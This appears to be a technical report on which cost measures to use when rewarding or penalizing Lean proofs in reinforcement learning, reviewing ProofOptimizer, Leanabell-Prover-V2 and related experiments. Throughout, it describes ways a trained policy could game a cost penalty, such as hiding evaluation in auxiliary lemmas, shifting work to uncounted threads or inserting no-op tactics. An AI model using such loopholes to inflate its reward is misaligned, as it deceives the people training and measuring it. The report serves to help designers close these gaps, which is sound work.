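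A penalty on kernel time alone therefore gives a policy no reason to avoid slow tactics. Suppose one proof takes 60 seconds to elaborate and 0.01 seconds to check, and another takes half a second for each. The penalty on the first is 50 times smaller, although its total time is about 60 times as long. During training, Lean has to elaborate every attempt before the kernel can check a term, so the policy could make each attempt much slower without losing any reward.

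Besides searching, elaboration spends time rewriting some definitions. When Lean accepts a recursive definition whose termination needs a proof, it has to rewrite the definition without direct recursion. Ho noticed a wait at this point that seemed proportional to the time spent on the main body. Carneiro confirmed that Lean modifies the expression there, but doubted that the wait should normally be proportional to that time.

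A policy could also move evaluation out of the measured check. `native_decide` does this, but a ban on additional axioms stops it. `decide +kernel` is harder to detect because Lean puts its proof into an auxiliary lemma, which the kernel checks while the tactic is still running. If the training system later times only the main theorem's term, it misses the evaluation, since that term just refers to the lemma the kernel has already accepted. Timing every new declaration that the theorem depends on solves this.

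Even then, the measurement misses time the kernel spent on failed attempts. With the script `first | decide +kernel | omega`, the kernel may spend twenty seconds on an evaluation that gets stuck, after which `omega` proves the goal. Rechecking the finished term takes the kernel a few milliseconds. Only a measurement taken while the script runs includes the twenty seconds.

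## Heartbeats, instruction counts and wall-clock time

Heartbeats, processor instructions and elapsed time all measure the work done while a script runs, so they include failed searches that don't appear in the proof term. Lean counts heartbeats itself, while external tools usually measure instructions and elapsed time.

### What a heartbeat is

Lean 3 measured its timeout setting in heartbeats. In *Heartbeats*, a discussion started by Dorais (2021), Lean's original developer, Leonardo de Moura, defined the unit for Lean 4 as small object allocations, in thousands. An allocation reserves memory for a new object, such as a node of a term. "Small" means at most 4,096 bytes, according to docs.rs' *lean_sys*, a third-party translation of Lean's C header into Rust.

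With a timeout in seconds, the same proof could pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. Heartbeats count allocations, which depend much less on the machine, and *Timing* in The Lean Language Reference gives this as the reason for using them.

Lean measures heartbeats on two scales. The internal counter goes up by 1 for each small allocation, but settings and messages give the count in thousands, so the usual limit of 200,000 heartbeats allows 200 million small allocations. Lean's *Heartbeats* documentation says to divide internal counts by 1,000 before comparing them with a limit.

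Freeing memory doesn't lower the heartbeat count. De Moura's example is a program that allocates and frees memory in a loop, which uses many heartbeats but little memory. Similarly, if a failed `nlinarith` search creates a million objects, Lean discards them but still counts them.

Lean resets the count before each command, such as a theorem or a definition. De Moura confirmed that splitting a long proof into lemmas therefore helps it stay under the limit. Splitting may not reduce the total work, so a penalty has to sum the heartbeats of every command the policy writes.

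The line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` at the top of a prover's file removes the heartbeat limit, but Lean still counts heartbeats. Without that limit, the training system has to rely on its own time limit. Type-class search has a separate heartbeat limit, `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`.

Running Lean code requires a time limit even when a heartbeat limit is set. When Leni Aniva asked in 2024 how to run Lean code with a timeout, Sebastian Ullrich explained that the heartbeat limit works only if the running code checks it often enough. The limit in force may also differ from the one the user set. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, reported a timeout at 200,000 heartbeats after setting 1 million on the command line and 1 billion in the file. One reply suggested that Lean might divide the limit by 5 in some places, which would reduce the command-line setting to 200,000,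 but nobody confirmed it.

### Counting the heartbeats of a proof

Mathlib has a command for counting heartbeats:

```
set_option Elab.async false in
#count_heartbeats in
theorem foo : 42 = 6 * 7 := rfl
```

Mathlib's documentation gives a result of around 51 for this theorem. Kim Morrison posted the command's source code in *count_heartbeats bug?*, a discussion started by Commelin (2024). The command reads the internal counter, elaborates the theorem with the limit set to 0, reads the counter again and divides the difference by 1,000.

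The count leaves out parsing and loading imports, which happen before the first reading. It includes elaborating the theorem's statement, which the policy usually doesn't choose. One can estimate that part by taking the count for the same theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and then subtract it from the total.

The first line of the example turns off asynchronous elaboration. Since version 4.19, released in May 2025, Lean can elaborate proofs in parallel on several threads, and each thread has its own heartbeat counter. Without that line, the command may read the counter of a thread that did almost none of the work.

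The `count_heartbeats` command can report far too few heartbeats when asynchronous elaboration is on. Kudryashov (2025) suspected this in April, in *Is count_heartbeats broken*, and in September Michael Stoll posted a clear example. The command reported 336 heartbeats for a lemma that took several seconds, but 126,266 with asynchronous elaboration turned off. A reward based on the first number would have barely penalized this slow proof. Morrison then proposed a fix that makes the command turn off asynchronous elaboration automatically. Turning it off explicitly works in versions without the fix.

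Stoll's example also gives a rough idea of how long a heartbeat lasts. Lean's profiler attributed 3.5 seconds to one tactic and 4.3 seconds to type checking by the kernel. That comes to about 16,000 heartbeats per second, so the usual limit would be about 12 seconds. The rate will differ on other machines and for other kinds of work.

The command is safer to run on a finished file than in an editor. It removes the heartbeat limit, so Lean can't cancel it when the user types, and every edit may start another copy. Morrison said that hundreds of copies can build up, which may explain the freezes that Piotrowski described.

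A small change to a script can greatly change its heartbeat count. Johan Commelin compared two proofs that apply the same lemma to the same fact `hf`. One ends in `Function.Injective.sbtw_map_iff hf` and takes 146,454 heartbeats. The other ends in `hf.sbtw_map_iff` and takes 762. ProofOptimizer's function counts the first ending as two tokens and the second as one, so a token penalty would barely distinguish them.

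### Separating the kernel's share

Wojciech Nawrocki's method from the previous section counts only the kernel's heartbeats, by giving the kernel the finished proof a second time. This function adapts his code to theorems:

```
def kernelHeartbeats (thm : TheoremVal) : CoreM Nat := do
  let copy := { thm with name := thm.name ++ `copy }
  let (_, n) ← withOptions (Elab.async.set · false) <|
    withHeartbeats <| withoutModifyingEnv <| addDecl (.thmDecl copy)
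  return n / 1000
```

Here `addDecl` has the kernel check the copy, `withHeartbeats` measures how much the heartbeat counter increases during the check, and the last line converts the result to the units that Lean's settings use.

A complete result requires adding up the counts for every new declaration that the theorem depends on. Subtracting this sum from the heartbeats for the whole submission gives an estimate of the heartbeats used by elaboration, though the estimate still includes any kernel work on failed attempts.

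The kernel's share of the time varies widely. *Are We Fast Yet* (Ullrich, 2024), a talk about Lean's performance, reports that the kernel takes about 4% of Mathlib's build time and type-class inference takes 45%. But in Stoll's lemma, the kernel took more than half of the time that the profiler reported, so the Mathlib average is a poor estimate for any single proof.

### Work that heartbeats miss

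Heartbeats measure computation only indirectly, so a program that allocates little can run for a long time with a low count. De Moura gives the example of programs that allocate a few big chunks of memory, such as large arrays. The Lean Language Reference describes a function, `IO.addHeartbeats`, that programmers can use to raise the count for code that avoids allocation, but this helps only where they call it.

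Arithmetic on ordinary numbers is probably such a case. The code in docs.rs shows that Lean can store a number that fits in a machine word without allocating an object for it. Suppose a compiled tactic tests whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime by dividing it by every odd number up to its square root. It would perform about 759 million divisions, possibly with hardly any allocations.

Very large numbers should have a similar effect, for a different reason. Multiplying two million-digit numbers takes a lot of work but produces a single new number. The kernel uses special routines for arithmetic on numerals, so a proof by `decide` could involve heavy calculation of this kind and still have a low heartbeat count. Neither effect appears in Lean's documentation, but both follow from the definition of a heartbeat, and a designer could test them by comparing heartbeats with processor time.

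Compiled code can also avoid allocations that the kernel would make for the same calculation, for example by changing an array in place. `native_decide` therefore probably uses fewer heartbeats than `decide` on a long calculation. Checking the finished proof again doesn't repeat the calculation, since the kernel accepts the result as an axiom. The same is true of `bv_decide`, according to Lean's release notes.

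Heartbeats count allocations on one of Lean's own threads, so they also can't include the search by CaDiCaL, the external SAT solver that comes with Lean and that `bv_decide` calls. They can include the work of translating the problem for the solver and processing its answer.

The best-documented gap is that the counter misses work done on other threads, as Stoll's example shows. Turning off asynchronous elaboration fixes this for ordinary proofs, but a policy allowed to set options could turn it back on. A policy allowed to write its own tactics could start new threads or change the counter directly. The training system should forbid option changes and metaprogramming, or measure the whole Lean process from outside.

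### Instructions and elapsed time

Processors can count the instructions they execute, and a tool such as `perf stat` on Linux reports the total. This count includes arithmetic, compiled code and work on all of the program's threads, whether or not any of this allocates memory. It also includes outside solvers if the tool tracks the programs that Lean starts.

Wall-clock time is the total time a user waits, including delays unrelated to the proof. In Ullrich's measurements, importing Mathlib took 1.5 seconds. If a training system restarts Lean for each proof, this fixed delay can hide any difference between two proofs that each take a tenth of a second.

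Parallel work also complicates the comparison, because time summed over modules can far exceed elapsed time. Murrills (2026), in *radar*, asked about a benchmark that reported roughly 3 hours of interpretation time (running Lean code that has not been compiled) for a Mathlib build that took about 13 minutes. Joscha Mennicken confirmed that the 3 hours were a sum over all modules, many of which Lean had processed at the same time. A new linter, which checks code for common problems, raised this sum by 11 minutes, or 7%, but raised the elapsed time by only about 5 seconds, or 0.7%. The machines that normally test changes to Mathlib take closer to an hour for the same build, and they may have less capacity to run the extra work in parallel.

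A change to Lean's memory allocator shows how far the measures can diverge. Kha (2025), in *perf*, proposed switching to an allocator called mimalloc, and Lean adopted it in version 4.19. Before it was merged, an interim version gave these results:

| Benchmark | Instructions | Processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a large `omega` proof (`big_omega`) | +2.6% | +20.3% | +19.1% |
| a build from scratch (`lake build clean`) | −2.4% | +10.4% | −16.5% |

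An instruction that waits for memory can take far longer than one that doesn't, which may be why the `omega` proof became much slower with only slightly more instructions. The build used more total processor time but finished sooner, presumably because more of the work ran in parallel. The number of small allocations should have stayed about the same in both cases, so the heartbeat count probably wouldn't have changed.

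### How noisy the measurements are

The allocator benchmarks also show how noisy instruction counts and elapsed time are, because they report each change both as a percentage and in standard deviations. For the `omega` proof, a 2.6% increase in instructions was 92.5 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 0.03%. A 19.1% change in elapsed time was 17.4 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 1.1%. Elapsed time was therefore almost 40 times as noisy, even on a machine that runs one benchmark at a time, and it would probably be noisier on a busy training cluster.

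A common remedy for noisy timings is to run a program several times and keep the shortest time. *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* warns that this can be very misleading for all but the smallest benchmarks, because modern hardware and software have so many sources of variation.

Instruction counts vary too. Mathlib's developers use them to check each change to the library for slowdowns. Ullrich's talk equates 8 billion instructions with about one second, while the Lean Kernel Arena uses 6 billion, so such conversions are only approximate. In July 2025, *Benchmark instability* (Loreaux, 2025) reported unexplained differences of nearly 100 billion instructions over all of Mathlib, including in files that the changes under test could not have affected. Eric Wieser had seen reviewers treat such differences as real improvements or regressions. Ullrich offered to raise the threshold for reporting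 a difference from 10 to 20 billion instructions.

In December, Murrills (2025) found an even larger difference between two commits with identical contents, where one run used about 400 billion more instructions than the other (*Highly nondeterministic instruction count in radar?*). In the same discussion, Kevin Buzzard quoted an increase of 13.8 trillion instructions as 8.2%, which puts the total for Mathlib at roughly 170 trillion. The two instruction counts therefore differed by only about 0.24%, or 50 seconds of processor time by Ullrich's conversion, but the benchmarking site still flagged the difference as significant.

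Henrik Böving explained that Lean runs tasks concurrently and uses caches that depend on memory addresses, which change from run to run. He said that turning off asynchronous elaboration would reduce the variation somewhat, but the benchmark would then no longer reflect what users experience. A reward doesn't have to reflect that, so a training system can turn asynchronous elaboration off.

Heartbeats probably vary for the same reason, since Lean has to repeat work and allocations when it misses a cache entry. The variant `#count_heartbeats!` runs a command ten times and reports the range and standard deviation. For the definition `def f := 37`, Mathlib's documentation shows counts of 7 and 8 heartbeats. A one-heartbeat difference hardly matters for a proof that takes 100,000, but it could decide which of two very short proofs gets the higher reward.

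### Why counts don't carry over between versions

Lean's developers keep making elaboration faster, which changes the heartbeat counts of unedited proofs. In May 2023, Mathlib had 31 places where someone had set the heartbeat limit by hand (Tan, 2023, *maxHeartbeats*). On an experimental branch of Lean, 29 of these settings were unnecessary. Ullrich's talk lists three changes to Lean from around that time that cut Mathlib's build time by 25%, 15% and 20%. If each percentage applies to the time left by the previous change, the three together cut the build time by almost half.

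According to Lean's June 2026 release notes, evaluating a tactic's configuration now takes about 6.2% of the time it took before. A proof that calls many tactics with special settings would benefit more than one that spends its time in a single long search, so no fixed factor can convert old counts into new ones.

Changes to Mathlib can also affect a proof's heartbeat count. When someone adds a lemma to the database that `simp` uses, every later call to `simp` has one more lemma to consider. Mathlib's documentation advises authors not to set a limit just above what their proof needs, because an unrelated change to Mathlib may push the proof over it. When a proof needs more heartbeats than the current limit allows, `#count_heartbeats` suggests a new limit by doubling 200,000 until it is high enough.

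A training system that rewards savings in heartbeats should therefore measure the original and new proofs with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. After an upgrade, it has to measure the original proofs again. Otherwise the policy could earn a reward because Lean itself got faster, or lose one because a new lemma made `simp` slower.

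## What happened when provers were rewarded for short or cheap proofs

Models trained to shorten Lean proofs produce much shorter scripts. Most of these scripts also run faster, but a few run many times slower. In one experiment, choosing among candidate proofs by heartbeats instead of length removed the slow cases, with only slightly less shortening. The evidence is weaker for provers that must find proofs themselves. The rewards in these Lean experiments were based on script length, tactic counts or a time limit, not on heartbeats, term size or kernel time.

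### How ProofOptimizer learned to shorten proofs

Language models have found shorter proofs since at least 2020, when GPT-f, an early neural prover, produced 23 verified proofs shorter than those in Metamath's library, according to Gu and colleagues.

ProofOptimizer began as a general language model with 7 billion parameters and was first trained on Lean code and mathematics. Its practice proofs came from written solutions of mathematical problems, which were split into steps and turned into 518,000 separate theorems. Removing those that standard tactics could prove immediately left 307,000. An existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 145,000 of these, and no person wrote shortened versions of the proofs.

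Gu and colleagues then trained the model in two ways. In expert iteration, the model writes four candidate simplifications of each proof, and Lean checks them. If the shortest correct candidate is at most 80% as long as the original, the model learns to imitate it. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. One version of ProofOptimizer went through three rounds.

Another version had two rounds of expert iteration followed by reinforcement learning. Its reward for turning a proof *x* into a proof *y* was the fraction of the length saved:

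R(*x*, *y*) = (|*x*| − |*y*|) / |*x*| if Lean accepts *y* and |*y*| ≤ |*x*|, and R(*x*, *y*) = 0 otherwise,

where |*x*| is the number of lexical tokens in *x*. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, with |*y*| − |*x*| on top. This is almost certainly a misprint. Taken literally, it would give −0.75 for cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 and 0 for a proof that Lean rejects, so training would teach the model to fail.

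The model writes eight candidates for each proof, and the training algorithm compares each candidate's reward with the average of the eight. Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens, one correct candidate has 50, another has 150, and the other six fail. The rewards are 0.75, 0.25 and six zeros, with an average of 0.125. The 50-token proof scores 0.625 above the average, so training makes it much more likely. The 150-token proof scores 0.125 above the average and becomes slightly more likely, while the failures become less likely. If all eight fail, the algorithm skips them.

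This reward treats a correct proof of unchanged length the same as a failure. That is harmless for a model that starts from a correct proof, because the user can keep the original. A prover that has to find the proof would also need a reward for correctness.

### One attempt or the best of many

The test proofs also came from Goedel-Prover-V2, 194 of them for miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, and 75 for PutnamBench. Gu and colleagues first ran a linter that deletes tactics that do nothing. The table shows the average percentage by which each model then shortened the remaining text, using one attempt per proof or the best of 32 attempts.

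| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Starting model | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

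Reinforcement learning did much better than expert iteration when the model had one attempt, but slightly worse when it had 32. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's attempts becoming less diverse, which makes extra attempts less useful.

The reward encourages this because training raises the average reward of a single attempt. Suppose one way of rewriting a proof always saves 50%, and a riskier way saves 90% but works only one time in ten. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.09, so training favors the safe way. But with 32 attempts, the risky way succeeds at least once about 97% of the time, for an expected saving of 87%. A designer who plans to sample many proofs and keep the best one may therefore get smaller savings by training on the average.

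For the last row of the table, training continued on the test proofs. This needs no reference answers, since Lean checks every attempt, and it would be a reasonable way to shorten a particular library. The result is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new proofs.

### Shortening the same proof repeatedly

Gu and colleagues got their shortest proofs from the expert-iteration model, without the reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 candidates for each proof, kept the shortest correct one and gave it back to the model. After six such rounds, they ran two more with 1,024 candidates per proof in each round, for a total of 2,432 per proof. The average length fell from 334 to 75 tokens on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench.

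They report average reductions of 87.9% and 57.2% per proof. The total number of tokens fell by less, about 78% and 45%, because long proofs shrank by a smaller fraction than short ones. Long proofs have more to cut, but the model is more likely to introduce an error when rewriting them.

Many of the miniF2F proofs shrank to a single step, typically one call to an automated tactic such as `linarith`.

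Repairing failed candidates was less useful than sampling new ones. Gu and colleagues gave the failures to Goedel-Prover-V2 with Lean's error messages. It repaired 62% of them on miniF2F, but many repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after the linter cleaned them up, only 4.8% were shorter than the best proof ProofOptimizer had already found.

One argument for short proofs is that they make better training data. Gu and colleagues tested this by training their starting model separately on original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and on shortened proofs of the same theorems, which averaged 85. The model trained on the shortened proofs performed about 2% better on miniF2F. They call the experiment preliminary, and length may not be the only reason for the difference. ProofOptimizer, which produced the shortened proofs, was derived from the starting model, so its proofs may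 also have been closer in style to what that model already wrote.

### Shorter scripts usually ran faster

After the repeated shortening, 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs ran more than 10% faster and 56 ran more than 50% faster. "50% faster" means that the original took at least 1.5 times as long as the shortened proof. On PutnamBench, 50 of the 75 proofs ran more than 10% faster and 22 ran more than 50% faster. Proofs that were initially slower tended to speed up more.

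The remaining 80 miniF2F proofs got little or no faster, or got slower. Two of them took 12 and 15 times as long to run as before (see "Three shortened proofs").

Gu and colleagues also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 IMO, using about 3,000 hours of computation on H100 processors for each problem. They kept every lemma statement unchanged and shortened only the proofs.

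| Problem | Reduction in length | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 2% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 2% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 45% |

The reductions in length are similar, but the reductions in running time range from almost nothing to nearly half. The proof of Problem 3 lost more than 8,000 tokens, yet its running time hardly changed. The deleted text must have taken little time to run, or else its shorter replacements took about as long.

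### Choosing by heartbeats instead

Gu and colleagues then repeated the eight rounds with the same expert-iteration version of the model, but this time they kept the correct candidate with the fewest heartbeats. They counted heartbeats with Mathlib's command and turned off asynchronous elaboration, which avoids the undercounting described in the previous section.

| | Original | Chosen by length | Chosen by heartbeats |
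|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| Average tokens, PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |
| miniF2F proofs over 10% faster | | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F proofs over 50% faster | | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |

Choosing by heartbeats made proofs on miniF2F 21 tokens longer on average, but 24 more proofs passed the 10% mark and 25 more passed the 50% mark. Average heartbeats fell from 36,300 to 10,400 on miniF2F and from 221,000 to 111,000 on PutnamBench.

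No miniF2F proof ended up slower than its original. The method partly guarantees this, because it never replaces the original with a candidate that uses more heartbeats. But the rule doesn't limit running time directly, so the result also means that heartbeats tracked running time well on these proofs.

On miniF2F, the average reduction in heartbeats per proof was 57%, but the total fell by about 71%, so the proofs that used the most heartbeats had the largest percentage reductions. Length followed the opposite pattern, with the longest proofs shrinking by the smallest percentage. The heartbeat pattern would benefit a designer who wants to reduce the total computation needed to check a large collection of proofs.

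The linter's effect shows the difference between the two measures most clearly. Deleting tactics that did nothing shortened the miniF2F proofs by an average of 9.2% but reduced their heartbeats by only 0.2%. Removing such tactics makes a proof easier to read but hardly speeds up checking, because Lean does very little work to run them.

### Correlation, selection and training

Gu and colleagues find that proofs with more tokens generally need more heartbeats. But this correlation doesn't guarantee that shortening a particular proof will reduce its heartbeats. Picking the shortest of 2,432 candidates is likely to yield a proof that is short for an unusual reason, such as relying entirely on a slow tactic. This kind of selection caused the severe slowdowns.

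Training puts more pressure on a measure than selection does. Suppose a model uses a trick that lowers the measured count without lowering the actual work in one of every 10,000 candidates. A search through 2,432 candidates would find the trick about 22% of the time, and it would be just as rare on the next proof. In reinforcement learning, every rewarded use makes the trick more common, until the model may use it wherever it works.

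Gu and colleagues used heartbeats only for selection, not for training, so the model had no chance to learn to exploit gaps in the count. A policy trained on heartbeats might shift work to other threads or to arithmetic on very large numbers, which the counter largely misses. It might not do so if ordinary ways of saving work are easier to find.

The lengths in the experiment also depend on the model, whose earlier training had taught it to write short scripts. Even the candidates with the fewest heartbeats were therefore likely to be short. A policy trained on heartbeats from the start could learn to write longer scripts with more explicit steps, like the original proof of `aime_1984_p1`, so the trade-off of 21 tokens for the extra speed may not carry over to training.

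### Adding a tactic count to a prover's reward

ProofOptimizer starts from a finished proof, while Leanabell-Prover-V2 has to find the proof itself. Ji and colleagues tested a reward based on the number of tactics when training Leanabell-Prover-V2. A version whose reward depended only on success or failure solved 68.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. Another version, with a tactic-count term of weight 1 added to the reward for correct proofs, solved 69.2%.

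The difference of 0.8 percentage points is about two problems out of 244 and could easily be chance. The same benchmark table reports a standard deviation of 0.5 points for another prover of this size, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which scored 75.6% with the same number of attempts. Ji and colleagues also got the same increase, from 68.4% to 69.2%, without changing the training, by letting the model revise its proofs up to three times instead of once after seeing Lean's error messages.

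It isn't even clear what the reward encouraged, because the printed formula adds the tactic count instead of subtracting it (see "How many tactics are there?"):

R = R_success + λ · (number of tactics), with λ = 1.

If the code followed this formula, a correct proof with 20 tactics would earn 20 points on top of a success reward of around 1. The policy could then increase its reward almost without limit by inserting tactics that do nothing.

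With the sign reversed, the same proof would earn about −19, and the policy could earn more by failing, as with the line penalty in the first section. The training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of attempts without changing their order.

Both versions should have changed the number of problems solved by much more than two, so the code may scale the count in a way that the formula omits. The comparison reports success rates but not proof lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to write more tactics or fewer. The result shows only that some reward based on the tactic count did not noticeably reduce the number of problems solved.

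Ji and colleagues tried two other additions to the reward in the same way, but kept the simple reward. With a bonus for powerful automation, the prover solved 68.0% of the problems, about one problem fewer than with the simple reward. With a bonus for tactics that close many goals, it solved 67.2%, about three fewer.

### Time limits during training

A time limit also penalizes slow proofs. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained the same prover with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof and compared the results on miniF2F and ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems.

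The 5-second limit gave the worst results. Even fairly simple proofs often took longer than that, so the policy received too few rewards to learn from. Limits of 10, 15 and 30 seconds worked much better, and 15 gave the best overall balance. Surprisingly, the 10- and 15-second limits sometimes gave better results than the 30-second limit, even though they rejected more of the correct proofs.

Kim and Yun suggest that a tighter limit steers the policy toward short, standard proofs, which generalize better to new problems. This is plausible, because their model writes only Lean code, and longer outputs are slower to check and more likely to contain an error. But repeated evaluations in their main experiments had standard deviations of up to 0.8 percentage points, so a small advantage for the tighter limit over the 30-second limit could be noise. They also compared only success rates and output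 length, not how quickly Lean checked the proofs.

A time limit is a coarse penalty. With a limit of 15 seconds, speeding up a proof from 16 seconds to 14 turns a failure into a success, but speeding it up from 14 seconds to 1 doesn't change the reward. A limit therefore discourages extremely slow proofs but gives the policy no reason to speed up proofs that already finish in time.

### A cost for every step

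Some provers search for a proof one step at a time, so their developers can penalize each step directly. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, penalizes every proof step. The paper adopts the idea for Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols such as those behind Wi-Fi and 5G. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier prover, also uses a trained neural network to guide a tree search.

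A Tamarin proof is a tree too. Each step refines a description of possible attacks, sometimes by splitting it into cases, until every case leads to a contradiction or Tamarin finds an attack. The reward for a step is

R = −(1 + α · t + β · b + τ · h),

where α, β and τ are weights and:

- 1 is the fixed cost of any step;
- t is the time Tamarin took, divided by a maximum value and capped at 1;
- b measures growth in the number of steps available next;
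- h is an extra penalty if the step first exceeded its time limit and then succeeded with a longer one.

Suppose α = 1 and the other two penalties are zero. A step that takes almost no time counts as 1, a step that takes half the maximum time counts as 1.5, and any step at or above the maximum counts as 2. The search would therefore favor one slow step over three quick ones. The cap keeps a single slow measurement from outweighing everything else in the proof, but a step that takes ten times the maximum counts the same as one that just reaches it, unless it triggers the penalty for exceeding the time limit.

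The network learns to predict the total future reward from each point in the search. With only the fixed penalty per step, a point n steps from the end of a proof has a value of about −n. The search converts this to a score of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is at most 1, and favors points with high scores. At γ = 0.9, a point one step from the end scores 1 and a point eleven steps away scores 0.35. The penalty therefore affects the search itself as well as the choice among finished proofs.

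When a proof splits into cases, the search uses the value of the worst one. The total penalty is therefore roughly that of the branch with the largest penalty, not of the whole proof, similar to counting only the tactics on the longest branch.

Cosler and colleagues nevertheless report the size of the whole proof, which usually fell. The table shows average sizes for four of their 16 case studies. Each pair of columns covers only the properties that both methods proved, so the trained system has two values for the same protocol.

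| Protocol | Standard search | Trained system | Human-written heuristics | Trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G handover (EPS N26) | 9,531.7 | 17.3 | 85.8 | 24.4 |
| 5G AKA | 1,679.0 | 148.8 | 73.3 | 118.6 |
| WireGuard | 77.4 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| WPA2 | 903.7 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 |

In every case study, the trained system's proofs were on average no longer than those from the standard search. They were often shorter than proofs found with human-written heuristics, but not for 5G AKA or WireGuard. The comparison somewhat favors the trained system, because it uses the best of several configurations for each property.

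The step cost probably accounts for only part of the reduction. Tamarin's standard search always applies the step that its heuristic ranks highest, while the new system explores alternatives. Exploration alone could avoid many of the detours that make a proof thousands of steps long. Isolating the effect of the step cost would require running the same search with and without it.

For most protocols, the trained system found shorter proofs without proving fewer properties. With its best single configuration, it proved 73 of the 85 WPA2 properties, compared with 43 for the standard search. The main exception was SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components, where it proved 37 of 49 properties and the standard search proved 43. Expanding a single point in the SPDM search could take up to 90 minutes, and Cosler and colleagues attribute the result mainly to these delays, which left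 the system little opportunity to explore. A time penalty can steer a search away from slow steps, but the system has to run some of them first to learn that they are slow.

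## Choosing the measure a penalty should target

The right measure depends on the penalty's purpose, which may be to make proofs readable, make training runs cheaper, let others recheck proofs with little computation, keep stored files small or produce good training data.

### Matching measures to purposes

For proofs that people will read, the lexical token count is the best target, because it measures the source text without discouraging descriptive names. However, the shortest proof is often not the clearest. A designer can penalize only the tokens above a set length, so that a policy gets no extra reward for deleting helpful steps from a proof already within that length.

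The target length should depend on the theorem. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examines this for a model that solves math problems in ordinary language, using 3,000 problems with eight stored attempts each. Correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones, so any single limit is too loose for easy problems or too strict for hard ones. When each problem had its own limit, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers, only about 1% of problems gave no training signal.

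Writing proofs and checking them both take time in a training run. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained a prover with 8 billion parameters, and each training step took about 1,050 seconds. Checking 1,024 proofs in Lean on 64 parallel workers took 420 of those seconds, and the rest went into writing the proofs and updating the model. The number of tokens in the model's whole response, including its reasoning, is a good measure of the computation spent on writing, and heartbeats are a good measure for checking.

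The slowest proofs matter most because a training step can't finish until Lean has checked every proof. Going from 64 to 96 workers raised throughput by less than 1%. A limit on checking time per proof therefore seems more suitable than a penalty on the average, but it also rejects correct proofs. When Milikic and colleagues lowered the limit from 60 seconds to 13, checking time fell from 420 seconds per step to 90, but the share of miniF2F problems the trained prover solved in one attempt also fell, from 62.4% to 59.8%. Even the 60-second limit rejected many correct proofs. With a limit of 600 seconds, Lean finished checking 797 of 870 proofs that had timed out, and 58.1% of those 797 were correct.

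Kim and Yun, by contrast, got good results with limits of 10 and 15 seconds, so the best limit probably depends on the prover, the problems and the machine. A designer can avoid some of the loss by keeping the hard limit high and giving slow correct proofs a somewhat lower reward instead of none. This saves time only after the policy has learned to avoid slow proofs.

Kernel checking cost, summed over all new declarations, is the right measure for people who recheck finished proofs. A ceiling on this cost affects only the rare proofs that take seconds to check, so the measure is useful even though the cost is usually small. People who rebuild a project from source also have to run the tactics, so heartbeats are the better measure for them.

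If the aim is small files, the penalty can target shared size or, more directly, the number of bytes a proof adds to the `.olean` file. That number is the file's size when compiled from the policy's submission, minus its size when compiled from only the theorem's statement with `sorry` as the proof. It includes the digits of large numerals, which a node count leaves out. With either measure, a policy can keep the file small by leaving a long evaluation to the kernel, so the penalty needs a ceiling on kernel time.

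The best test of training data is how well a model performs after training on it. Proof length, counted in the model's own tokens, is still a reasonable first filter, because the model has to learn to predict each token. The preliminary training experiment by Gu and colleagues gives this some support. However, a model may learn little from a one-line brute-force proof that helps with problems too large for brute force. A limit on heartbeats would remove the slowest such proofs, and keeping a more explicit proof alongside the short one would preserve the intermediate steps.

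The table compares the measures on the assumption that the training system forbids extra axioms, new macros and option changes, and that the measures of the term, the file and the kernel cover every new declaration.

| Measure | What it covers | Main thing a policy can hide from it | Cost to compute | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | the text, including names | work inside tactics | almost none | exact |
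| Lexical tokens | names, numerals and symbols | work inside tactics | almost none | exact |
| Tactic count | commands in the script | long direct terms | parsing by Lean | exact for a fixed counting rule |
| Tree size | every occurrence of every node | evaluation by the kernel | elaboration and one pass over the term | stable for fixed versions |
| Shared size | each different node once | evaluation by the kernel | elaboration and one pass over the term | stable for fixed versions |
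| Stored bytes | the saved declarations | evaluation by the kernel | two compilations | stable for fixed versions |
| Heartbeats | small allocations, including failed searches | arithmetic on very large numbers | one run | small variation |
| Instructions | all work by the Lean process | outside solvers, unless tracked | one run with a profiler | small variation |
| Wall-clock time | the total wait | work spread over many processors | one run on a quiet machine | noisy |
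| Kernel time | checking the finished term | searches by tactics | elaboration and a second check | noisy, differs between checkers |

### Four proofs of one theorem

Suppose a policy finds four correct proofs of the same theorem. Heartbeats cover the whole run, including the kernel's work.

| Proof | How it works | Tokens | Shared size | Heartbeats | Kernel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
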